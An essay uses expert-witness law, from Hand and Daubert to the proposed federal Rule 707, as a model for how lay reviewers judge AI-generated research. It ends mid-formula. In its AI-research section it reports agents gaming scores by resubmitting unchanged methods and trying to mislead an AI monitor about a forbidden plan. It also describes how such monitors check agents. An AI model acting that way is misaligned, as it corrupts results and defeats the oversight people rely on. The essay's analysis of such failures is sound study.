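# Opposing and Neutral Expert Witnesses as Models for AI Systems That Explain Research

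## Why non-experts must judge experts, in court and over AI research

An ordinary witness may normally report only what he or she saw or heard. An expert witness may also give the court opinions, based on training or experience that the judge and jury lack. For example, a physician may testify about the cause of an injury, or an engineer about why a machine failed. The expert may have known nothing of the case until a lawyer got in touch. The person who decides how much weight to give those opinions is nearly always a lay judge, meaning someone who must settle a technical question without being an expert in it. Jurors are lay judges, and so are most trial judges when the subject is medicine or engineering. A human reviewer who must accept or reject research carried out by an AI system is also a lay judge.

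Jurors routinely have to judge experts. Gross (1991), in *Expert Evidence*, reviewed reports on 529 California civil jury trials from 1985 and 1986 and found that experts testified in 86% of them. In 57% of all the trials, the two sides called opposing experts from the same general field, most often doctors.

### Hand's argument

In a 1901 law review article, Learned Hand, later one of the best-known American federal judges, asked how jurors could choose between two experts when each spoke from experience "confessedly foreign in kind" to the jurors' own. *Expert Evidence* (Saks, 2023) quotes the passage and calls the problem the "expert dilemma". A court calls experts because the jurors cannot answer the question themselves, but when the experts disagree, picking the right one seems to require the knowledge the jurors lack. Hand concluded that only a tribunal of people who already had the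 specialised experience could choose competently.

The argument is good, but it proves less than that. Choosing between two worked answers can take less knowledge than producing one. A juror who could never run a study of birth defects may still notice that an expert has changed his story, or that his figures do not add up. People often make such choices outside court too. Gross mentions patients deciding between treatments and members of Congress considering weapons systems.

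If Hand's argument is right, we cannot be sure that a lay judge has chosen for the right reason. Someone who cannot follow the science can still rely on something else, such as the expert's manner or apparent confidence, and the verdict looks the same from outside. Lawyers call this assessing credibility, which Saks thinks is "more of an illusion than a solution".

When experts openly disagree, the lay judge at least knows there is something to decide. Saks points to a worse case, in which one side has much easier access to a kind of expertise than the other. Then nobody contradicts the expert, and the lack of objection looks like agreement.

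### One case, three arrangements

Gross's case study is *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation*, which a federal court in Georgia decided in 1985. Katie Wells had severe birth defects. Her mother had used Ortho's spermicide before and after conceiving her, and the family claimed that the product had caused the defects and that the company should have warned of the risk. Judge Marvin Shoob heard two weeks of evidence without a jury. The disputed questions depended entirely on experts who contradicted each other, and he explained in detail how he had weighed their testimony. He considered their training, the consistency of what they said, and their demeanour and tone. Perhaps most important, he wrote, he tried to work out their motives and biases.

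On that basis, Shoob found the family's main expert, Bruce Buehler, open, balanced and good at explaining technical terms in plain words, and considered him the most credible witness in the case. He gave little weight to Paul Stolley, a distinguished epidemiologist (a specialist in the occurrence and causes of disease) who testified for the company. Stolley sounded certain under friendly questioning but less certain under hostile questioning. Shoob awarded $5.1 million. The appeal court reduced the award to a little over $4.7 million but otherwise agreed with him.

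Gross calls the decision "absolutely wrong", and he has a strong case. Babies whose mothers used spermicides were no more likely to have birth defects than other babies, and a panel of the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded in 1983 that manufacturers need not warn of such a risk. The experts who persuaded the judge included four pharmacists and a specialist in birth defects, but no epidemiologist. The company's experts conceded that nobody could rule out a small increase in risk. Gross accepts this but replies that it is far from proof. He also says, fairly, that one error is not enough to condemn a whole system. The case is useful because a conscientious judge wrote down his reasons, and many of them concern things that a judge without scientific training can observe in court.

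Shoob heard party-retained experts, whom one side of a dispute chooses, prepares and pays. Each side has a motive to expose the weak points of the other's case, and an equally strong one to hire whoever will say what it needs. A court-appointed expert, whom the court chooses and who answers to the court, might have served him better, because a neutral epidemiologist could have told him how the field read the studies. Gatekeeping happens earlier, when the court decides, before anyone hears the evidence, whether an expert's method is reliable enough to be heard. Here the court would have had to decide whether a pharmacist's reading of epidemiological studies met that standard.

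Neither alternative avoids Hand's problem, since a judge who lacks the expert knowledge must still choose the neutral expert or assess the method. Neutral advice can also fail to persuade. The panel's finding was about the closest thing to neutral advice in the case, and Shoob discounted it, partly because one of the company's experts had consulted for the panel.

### How the hired expert displaced the court's own advisers

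English courts once relied much more on experts they chose themselves. According to Times Higher Education's *Silt deposits scientists in key position near bench*, they could appoint experts as jurors or name them as consultants whose advice the court and jury might adopt. For example, a jury of matrons, experienced in childbirth, decided whether a woman was pregnant. The parties could also call experts. Saks traces the courts' use of experts to 1345, when a court summoned surgeons to help determine whether a wound was fresh, and suggests that an expert may have first testified before a jury in 1620.

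Hired experts had difficulty testifying under the rule that witnesses could swear only to what they had perceived and had to leave inference to the jury. *Folkes v Chadd* tested that rule. The harbour at Wells-next-the-Sea in Norfolk was silting up, and the harbour commissioners blamed an embankment that kept the sea off nearby meadows. The side defending the embankment called John Smeaton, a celebrated civil engineer. According to the directory Expert Witness, the trial judge refused to let the jury hear him because he would give opinion, not fact. But whether the embankment had caused the silting was a matter of judgement, which no witness could swear to from observation. In 1782 Lord Mansfield, Chief Justice of the King's Bench, overruled the refusal. *Bearing witness*, in Chemistry in Australia, quotes his ruling that "the whole case is a question of opinion from the facts agreed upon".

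Accounts differ on how much the ruling changed. *Expert Witness* calls the case the first recorded use of an expert witness, but earlier examples in Saks show that it was not. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *How John Smeaton helped transform expert testimony* claims only that Smeaton's evidence "cemented a trend" of parties bringing their own experts. That fits better with Aizenman's Oxford thesis, which has a chapter on expert witnesses in patent law before 1782 and says civil engineers emerged as partisan witnesses in 1780–1784.

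Once a party could present its own expert's opinion to the jury, it had little reason to leave the matter to an adviser it had not chosen. In 1901, Hand wrote that expert juries and court advisers still existed in theory but had been replaced in practice by hired witnesses. He thought the history explained this arrangement but did not justify it.

### The same problem over AI research

By 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and carry out long tasks using tools such as a computer and the web) were producing research results faster than people could check them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents search for training methods that reduce ten familiar faults in language models, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers). Five agents worked on each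 fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and sent the model to a separate evaluator for scoring.

Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers contributed ideas for seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. However, the humans had only one attempt, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

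Because nobody was going to rerun 1,601 methods, Chen and colleagues had each agent, before training, write a "mini-paper" describing the method, its motivation and its data. The agent could not change the mini-paper once results came in. One AI monitor checked the code against the rules, and another checked that the mini-paper matched the code. These precautions are sensible, but a human reader still starts from a text that one AI system wrote and another approved. Reading all 1,601 mini-papers at an hour each would take one person forty working weeks.

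A later check, also done by AI, flagged 39 of the methods as cheating. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method so that noise might raise its score. In eight it had tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a forbidden plan, shaping its explanation to win approval. Chen and colleagues did not report any of the 39 as the best method for its fault. The count includes only the cheating that this check caught.

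Chen's agents tried to improve benchmark scores, and their work was judged largely by those scores. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research that has no such score. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and time on rented processors to produce a conference paper. The original authors then graded the results as referees would, giving a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

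The agents handled the engineering well enough, reviewing the literature, debugging crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments almost unaided, but their judgement failed. On the tabular question, the agent tested a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal was available, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or faked results to make a better story. Two papers are a small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the question their own way.

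The graders had also spent months on the same question, and hardly any reviewer of AI research will have that preparation. Without them, a reader would have had only the agents' own writing, which both graders found hard to follow, and the conflicting opinions of AI reviewing tools. One tool recommended accepting early drafts while the others were far less favourable, and both agents cited the favourable opinion in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer found many of the flaws that the human experts thought most damaging, but it listed them alongside numerous minor complaints, and a lay judge would have struggled to tell which ones mattered.

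### A claim to accept or reject

Suppose an agent reports that a training method removes sycophancy, a model's habit of giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth. A reviewer must accept or reject the claim. She can follow an argument and read some code, but she has never trained a model. She has an afternoon to study the mini-paper and a table of benchmark scores, with help from an AI explainer, an AI system that explains a research result to the human who must decide on it.

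The claim could be wrong in ways she could not see from the scores. The winning run may have been lucky. In Chen's study, the winning method for a fault was the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. The model may have learned the benchmark's format, or learned to contradict everybody. It may also have lost an ability that nobody measured, since Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. When they pushed the agents towards more novel methods in one experiment, the winning method for sycophancy did at least as well as before on the benchmarks but worse in an audit that used open-ended conversations.

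Then there is the word "removes". Chen and colleagues measure progress on a benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score, so 0 means no change and 1 means the fault is gone, as far as that benchmark can detect. They combine the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. When they tested which parts of their set-up mattered, using sycophancy as the example, the runs with the full set-up scored 23.3% and 29.4%. Those are real improvements, but a reviewer who accepted the word "removes" because of them would have been wrong.

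She can also make the opposite mistake and turn down a method that works. Measuring a lay judge's accuracy therefore takes two numbers, the share of wrong claims the judge accepts and the share of sound claims the judge rejects. A single percentage of correct decisions can hide either one. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewer that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, and the reviewer was never shown a good one. As Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record.

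How far to trust an accepted claim depends on how many of the submitted claims were wrong, as well as on the reviewer's judgment. Suppose a reviewer accepts 20% of wrong claims and rejects 10% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 claims are wrong, she accepts 55, of which 10 are wrong. If 90 are wrong, she accepts 27, of which 18 are wrong. Her error rates haven't changed, but two thirds of the claims she accepts are now wrong. AI agents that try hundreds of ideas and write up each one could easily produce a batch like the second.

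Counting either error requires knowing the right answers. NeurIPS twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, in 2014 and 2021, and Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. If a disputed paper had a right answer at all, one committee was wrong, but the comparison cannot show which committee it was or which of the two errors it made.

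## Screening experts and AI output before they are heard

Courts use gatekeeping to keep some experts from testifying before the jury. The judge who decides is usually a layperson in the expert's field, like the jurors, but has a narrower question to answer, written arguments from both sides, and time to read them.

### What happens when a party objects

In an American federal civil case, each side must tell the other before trial which experts it will call. A retained expert must also provide a written report of their opinions, the reasons for them and the data. The opposing lawyers review the report, usually with their own expert, and if they find a weakness they ask the judge to exclude the testimony. Judges can raise the issue themselves but seldom do. If nobody objects, even a very weak expert will normally testify before the jury.

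After an objection, the judge may rule on the written filings alone or hold a hearing without the jury, where the lawyers can question the expert. The side that wants to use the expert, called the proponent, must show that the testimony more likely than not meets each legal requirement. Lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. The proponent does not have to show that the opinion is right, so a judge who suspects that the expert is wrong should still let the jury hear an opinion that rests on adequate data and a reliable method.

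A judge can allow part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest. For example, a judge might let a toxicologist testify that a chemical can cause a disease but not that it caused this patient's disease. Jurors never learn what the judge excluded. If the party that called the expert cannot prove its case without the excluded opinion, the judge may end the case before trial. The opinion stays in the court file, so the losing side can ask an appeal court to look at it.

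### From general acceptance to reliable method

The oldest test still in use for screening expert testimony comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case. The defence wanted a psychologist, William Marston, to testify that James Frye's blood pressure showed he was telling the truth. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court in Washington agreed. It held that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs".

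Under *Frye*, the judge has to find out what scientists think of the science but doesn't have to understand it, which suits a lay judge. The test also keeps out good methods that are new and lets in bad ones that have a loyal following. The result depends heavily on whom the judge counts as the field, so the lie detector passes if the field is polygraph examiners.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) resembled the spermicide case. Two boys were born with severe birth defects after their mothers took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients and found none showing that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and their own reanalyses of the published data. The lower courts rejected this evidence, largely because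 nobody had published or peer-reviewed the reanalyses.

The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since 1975, had replaced *Frye* in the federal courts, and that trial judges must assess for themselves whether a method is scientifically valid. It suggested five considerations:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it;
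- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether there are standards controlling how people apply it;
- whether the field generally accepts it.

The Court described these factors as flexible, so a judge can admit testimony even if its method fails one of them. In discussing testing, the Court referred to falsifiability, the idea that some observation must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, wrote that he was at a loss to know what this meant and suspected that some trial judges would be too.

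The families lost again when the case returned to the appeal court in 1995. One of the judges' reasons was that none of the experts had studied Bendectin's effect on limbs before being hired. Another concerned what *Daubert* calls fit, meaning whether the evidence helps with the question the court has to decide. Suppose a drug multiplies the risk of a defect by R. Without further information about a particular child, the probability that the drug caused that child's defect is

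probability = (R − 1) / R

The probability that the drug caused the harm exceeds one half only if the drug more than doubles the risk. If an expert proved by flawless methods that the drug raised the risk by 50%, that probability would be one in three, which is too low to meet a court's "more likely than not" standard.

In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals used as insulating fluids. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with massive doses. The trial judge excluded their testimony. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion and said appeal courts should overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings can stand. *Joiner* also blurred the line *Daubert* had drawn between an expert's method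 and conclusion, because it said a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered".

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping to experts who rely on experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's tyre expert blamed a manufacturing defect whenever he found fewer than two of four physical signs that the driver had abused the tyre. The Court accepted that someone can learn from handling tyres, but held that experts must be as rigorous in court as people in their field are in their ordinary work. Nobody had shown that other tyre experts used his method to draw such fine distinctions.

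Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's specialised knowledge must help the jury or judge, and the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply those methods reliably to the case. The Supreme Court set the "more likely than not" standard for questions of admissibility in 1987, but the rule's text did not include it until 2023. In the meantime, many courts left the jury to weigh weak data or poor application of methods, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the body that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives as the reason for the amendment. Several states, including New York, still apply *Frye*.

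### The sycophancy claim under the *Daubert* factors

A reviewer deciding whether a training method removes sycophancy could treat the agent as the proponent. The agent would then have to show that its method is reliable, rather than the reviewer having to show that it isn't.

The agent should ask whether her test could have shown the claim to be false. A model that has learned to contradict everybody will do well on a benchmark in which the users are always mistaken, but badly once some of them are right. A benchmark without any users who are right therefore doesn't adequately test the claim.

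Her only substitute for peer review is the approval of AI monitors, and a faithful mini-paper about a useless method would pass their checks. The standards are better, because the agent could not revise its mini-paper afterwards or score its own work. General acceptance is little help in judging a method that an agent invented last week.

She should spend most of her time on the error rate. Suppose 150 methods all have no effect, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of three points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 150 will appear, on average, to have gained about eight points. Rerunning the winner with new random settings and new questions would show that the gain was due to chance. Ten half-hour reruns would take five hours, or much less in parallel.

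Then she has to compare the conclusion with the data, as in *Joiner*. The scores don't support the word "removes", so she could admit the narrower claim that the method reduces sycophancy on these benchmarks and exclude the rest.

She cannot screen the mini-paper for herself the way a judge screens a doubtful expert so that the jury doesn't have to hear the testimony. She must read the mini-paper to exclude it, and by then it may have influenced her, so someone else would have to do the screening. Judge Shoob would have had the same difficulty in the spermicide case, because he sat without a jury.

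### How well judges apply the tests

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin, Richardson and colleagues, 2001) confirmed Rehnquist's suspicion with a nationally representative survey of 400 state trial judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but when asked how they would apply the factors, only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4% of error rate. They understood peer review and general acceptance much better. They gave the most weight to general acceptance, which was the *Frye* test, so judges seem to have kept much of *Frye* under the newer standard.

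Explaining a term to an interviewer is a different task from spotting a bad study, and a judge in a real case would have lawyers to point out the study's faults. *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (Kovera and McAuliff, 2000) reports an experiment closer to what judges actually do. The researchers sent 144 Florida judges a summary of a sexual harassment case in which one side offered a psychologist's study. Some judges read a sound version of the study, while others read a version with no control group, with a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or with an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the result. The researchers also varied whether the study had passed peer review.

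Neither the flaws nor peer review made a detectable difference to whether the judges would admit the evidence. Only 17% would have admitted it, so if soundness made no difference, roughly five in six would also have rejected the good study. The judges rarely made the reviewer's error of accepting a wrong claim because they accepted few claims of any kind. They may have had other reasons for refusing, such as thinking that jurors could understand harassment without a psychologist, and nobody argued the point before them. Even so, the result gives no reason to think that a judge who evaluates a study without help will notice a missing control group.

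### What changed after *Daubert*

Judges became stricter in civil cases. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony in Federal Civil Trials* (Krafka, Dunn, Johnson and colleagues, 2002) compared two surveys that asked federal judges about their most recent civil trial with experts. In 1991, 75% of the judges had admitted all the expert testimony offered, compared with 59% in 1998. *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases Since the Daubert Decision* (Dixon and Gill, 2001) examined 399 written federal rulings from 1980 to 1999 and found that exclusions rose for several years after *Daubert* and then fell. One plausible reason for the fall is that lawyers learned which experts judges would exclude and stopped offering them. If so, exclusion rates understate the effect of gatekeeping, because they leave out the experts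 it deterred.

The wording of the test may matter less than this suggests. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, reasoned that a defendant sued in a state court with a lenient test would try to move the case to federal court. They compared New York, which kept *Frye*, with Connecticut, which switched to a *Daubert* test in 1997, and detected no difference in how often defendants moved their cases. Perhaps *Daubert* made judges more suspicious of experts, whichever test they formally applied.

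In criminal cases, by contrast, Groscup, Penrod, Studebaker and colleagues (2002) found no significant change in the rate of admission after the ruling. Their paper, *The Effects of Daubert on the Admissibility of Expert Testimony in State and Federal Criminal Cases*, examined 693 appeal decisions from before and after it. Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found that civil defendants won most of their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, but that the prosecution won all but six of the 67 federal appeal cases in which criminal defendants challenged its experts.

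*Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Research Council, 2009) makes it hard to believe that the prosecution's experts were simply better. It concluded that, apart from DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with a high degree of certainty. Courts had admitted fingerprint, bite-mark and hair comparisons for decades, often citing earlier decisions to do so. A company facing a large damages claim can pay experts to challenge the other side's science, but few criminal defendants can afford to. Gatekeeping depends on someone having the means and motive to object, and an AI developer's favourite benchmark could go unexamined for the same reasons.

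### AI output offered without an expert

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so when an expert relies on an AI tool, the judge can ask whether the expert understands it. In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a commercial tool had scored the importance of patents. In a New York case, the court repeatedly asked Microsoft Copilot the same question about an expert's calculation and got a different figure each time. But a party can also offer AI output without an expert, perhaps through a police officer who uploaded a photograph and read out the name the tool returned.

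Then the main hurdle is authentication, which requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party claims. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes *United States v. Gafford*, a prosecution for stealing mail, in its papers for a May 2026 meeting. A woman had posted an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her own address and followed it to the defendant's home. She could not say how it worked, but she had first tested one by posting it to her brother, and it had arrived. The appeal court thought this single test was enough.

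Another court was stricter under the same low standard. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, the government offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages that European officers had decrypted and organised by software. It had a certificate of where the files came from but no witness who knew how the process worked, and the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further support. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the committee's reporter, thinks it risky to depend on rulings like this one, because a printout can be authentic, in that it is exactly what the program produced, and still be wrong. The authentication rule on machine processes mentions accuracy, which adds to the confusion between authenticity and reliability. But according to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, Capra warned in an October 2025 memorandum that repealing the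 rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine output.

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which it released for public comment in August 2025. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) reproduces the opening of the text. The proposed rule covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same content coming from a witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. A final sentence exempted simple scientific instruments, such as a thermometer or an electronic scale.

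Of the 59 comments on the proposal, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* makes the main argument in favour, which is that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Opponents disliked the phrase "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, taken literally, it covers a computer printout. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, also called the rule overbroad, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Capra replied that the rule covers only output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. His answer is fair, but so many lawyers misread the draft that the wording clearly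 needed work.

Some critics wanted a rule with its own standards. Testimony that U.S. Courts (2026) published for a January hearing quotes a demand that the rule be "custom-made for its purpose", so that readers would not have to translate the vocabulary of human experts into that of algorithms. Capra objected that the same AI tool would then face one set of standards when an expert relied on it and another when no expert did. Other critics feared that the proposed rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Capra considered this a misunderstanding, since the existing rules already admit such output, and more easily than the proposed rule would.

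Participants also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. At the May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice called it anticipatory and said the department would rather have no Rule 707. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers who knows whom. Andrea Roth, a law professor advising the committee, observed that a judge could currently admit the AI tool's conclusions through a lay witness, without Rule 702 scrutiny.

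### The redraft of May 2026 and what followed

In May the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered three versions of a revised Rule 707. One required an expert to establish that the AI output was reliable before the judge could admit it. Another also required the expert to appear at trial, which would have left Rule 707 with little to add to Rule 702. Members preferred a middle version, under which the proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but the court may rely on other proof "in exceptional circumstances."

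The redraft applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It borrows a 2020 federal statute's definition of the term as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The redraft also drops the exemption for simple instruments and requires the proponent to give the other side reasonable notice.

The accompanying note is more useful to a reviewer of AI research than the rule itself. It tells judges to consider whether the system's input data are adequate and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case. Judges should also find out what records the system keeps and deletes, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system and can get access to it. The published note had contained only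 the first two of these points. When an AI explainer tells a reviewer that a training method works, that claim is itself AI output offered without an expert, so she could ask the same questions about the explainer as about the method.

The committee decided to consult technologists and lawyers before releasing the redraft for comment, and it heard panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the purpose was to evaluate whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes (convincing AI fabrications) were necessary and, if so, how to write them. The statutory definition had not settled the scope. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software.

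Deepfakes took up much of the meeting. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* quotes Shira Anderson, a policy adviser at OpenAI, who doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI-generated images in future. Yet only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge. By 3 November, Overley (2026) was reporting in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. No federal rule of this kind is in force, and AI output offered without an expert is still judged by the older, looser standards.

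### Cross-examination, explanation and validation

The committee is more worried about what happens after a judge admits the evidence. A lawyer can question a human expert in front of the jury about their data, assumptions and fee. Jurors see how the expert handles the questions, as Judge Shoob did with Stolley. An AI process cannot be cross-examined, and the committee expects that the other side may find it harder to reduce the weight jurors give to its output. The other side can still present contrary data, call an expert or show that the system has contradicted itself.

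In November, while the draft was out for comment, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) discussed it again and tentatively approved additions to the note. One was a suggested warning to jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "or unreliable" because a machine produced it. The May version drops "or unreliable", evidently because members had come to think that jurors were more likely to trust a machine too much than too little.

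A facial recognition program cannot be cross-examined, because it gives a match and a score and cannot answer questions about either. A language model will answer as many questions as a lawyer asks. Judge Karnow referred the committee to his article on how someone might cross-examine an expert AI system. But the model's account of how it reached a conclusion may not describe what happened inside it, and it has no fee or professional reputation to ask about. Its answers need checking against something else, such as the code or a rerun.

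The remaining dispute is whether good test results can replace an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted an expert in every case, because police officers often present the output of tools they have learned to operate but do not understand. Feigenson and Carney, in an article excerpted in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argue that testing can make up for the lack of an explanation. They borrow a question from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a textbook on AI. Would you rather fly in an experimental aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or in one with no explanation that has completed 100 flights without trouble?

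Most people would take the second aircraft, which supports the argument, but 100 safe flights in fine weather are little evidence of how an aircraft will handle a storm. Judging whether the tests resemble the case at hand usually takes an expert. For example, a facial recognition system may do well on sharp photographs and badly on a dark frame from a security camera. Feigenson and Carney also concede that adequate independent tests of generative AI for court use did not yet appear to exist, partly because developers keep their code secret.

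The committee has moved towards requiring experts. In the November version of its note, it wrote that the reliability standards would be difficult and sometimes impossible to meet without an expert. In the May version, it wrote that this would "ordinarily" be impossible. Under both versions, a judge should usually exclude output from a process that nobody can explain, unless training records and validation studies show a low error rate. The May version adds that the proponent should show "through an expert" how the machine was trained. But the jury might never see the expert. Roth noted that "provide an expert" could mean giving the judge a sworn statement before trial.

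### A sound method can still give a wrong result

Gatekeeping can exclude methods that nobody has tested or that do not fit the question, but it cannot show whether a good method failed in a particular case. A validation study measures only how often a method errs on average. Almost any judge would accept a test that errs once in a hundred uses, and it will still be wrong about some people. Gatekeeping can also exclude a true opinion if the expert reached it by an unreliable method. The *Daubert* Court expected cross-examination and opposing experts to deal with shaky evidence that was admitted.

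Screening can still help a reviewer a great deal. In the earlier batch of 100 claims, 90 were wrong, and the reviewer accepted 18 wrong claims and nine sound ones. If a screener first removed 70% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones, the reviewer would see 27 wrong claims and nine sound ones. If she still accepted 20% of the wrong claims and rejected 10% of the sound ones, she would accept on average 5.4 wrong claims and 8.1 sound ones. The share of accepted claims that are wrong would fall from two thirds to 40%.

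But her error rates might change. In the worst case, the 27 wrong claims that pass screening include all 18 that would have fooled her without it. She then accepts 18 wrong claims and about eight sound ones, so 69% of what she accepts is wrong, slightly more than with no screening. Something close to this could happen if she and the screener both rely on the same well-written mini-paper.

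## How being hired by one side changes what an expert says

Most experts whom the judge allows to testify work for one of the parties, and their testimony can become slanted in two ways. The lawyer may have picked someone who already held a helpful opinion, or the expert may have drifted towards the client's side after being hired, which is called adversarial allegiance. An expert who doesn't know which side is paying cannot drift towards it, but a lawyer can still choose not to use opinions that don't help.

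### From the first call to the deposition

A lawyer who needs a doctor to describe injuries from a car crash can choose almost any doctor and find out what she thinks before hiring her, while the only witnesses to the crash itself are the people who were in the street. Gross considers this the biggest difference between expert and ordinary witnesses. The lawyer's first conversation with an expert doesn't have to leave a record. One referral service Gross quotes offered to have a specialist give the lawyer an oral opinion, and to put it in writing only on request.

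Lawyers also choose experts for their manner. In a 1967 survey in the Los Angeles area, more than three quarters of the lawyers who replied said that something other than medical expertise, usually an impressive courtroom manner, often decided the choice. One lawyer liked his experts to be about 50, with some grey hair, a tweed jacket and a pipe. Judge Shoob paid close attention to demeanour in the spermicide case. He might have learned something from the demeanour of a witness neither side had picked, but when lawyers choose experts for their confidence, an expert may be in court because she is confident, whether or not she is right.

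A lawyer can also hire an expert just to keep the other side from using her, a practice known as parking. One litigator told Gross that he had organised a conference of the leading national experts in a field mainly for this purpose.

The law generally forbids paying ordinary witnesses more than a small fixed fee and expenses, but experts can negotiate their fees. The prospect of further work may influence them more than the fee. In California civil jury trials from 1980 to 1985, experts who testified in at least two such trials accounted for nearly 60% of expert appearances. Some doctors become known as plaintiffs' doctors and others as defendants' doctors, and the same side keeps hiring them. Gross doubts that outright lying is the main problem, because lawyers prefer, and can usually find, a witness who believes the testimony that helps their side.

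Lawyer and expert then prepare the testimony together. The lawyer supplies much of the information and can decide which question the expert answers. Gross imagines a company accused of discrimination in both hiring and promotion. Its lawyers give a statistician only the hiring records because they fear what she would find in the promotion records. Everything she tells the court about hiring may be true. She also knows that the opposing lawyer may attack her competence, or even her whole discipline, and she relies on her own side's lawyer to prepare her. One article advised lawyers not to press an expert for a conclusion until the expert was "an advocate of the client's cause".

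In a federal civil case, the expert signs a written report, and the opposing lawyer can question her under oath before trial in a deposition. According to *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026), a guide by the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the other side can find out her pay, the facts and data she considered, and any assumptions from the lawyers that she relied on. Since 2010 the rules have protected drafts of the report and most other communications between lawyer and expert, because the rule-makers had found that routine access to this material raised costs and led lawyers and experts to hide their communications. The other side can find out about experts the lawyer consulted but will not call only in exceptional circumstances, so it rarely learns how many the lawyer tried first.

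### How far selection alone can shift the evidence

Suppose that doctors assessing an injured worker would put her permanent disability at 30% on average, and that this is the right figure. Their opinions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them would say something between 20% and 40%. No doctor ever changes her mind for a client. The worker's lawyer consults n doctors picked at random and calls the one with the highest figure. On average that figure will be

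chosen opinion = mean + e(n) × standard deviation

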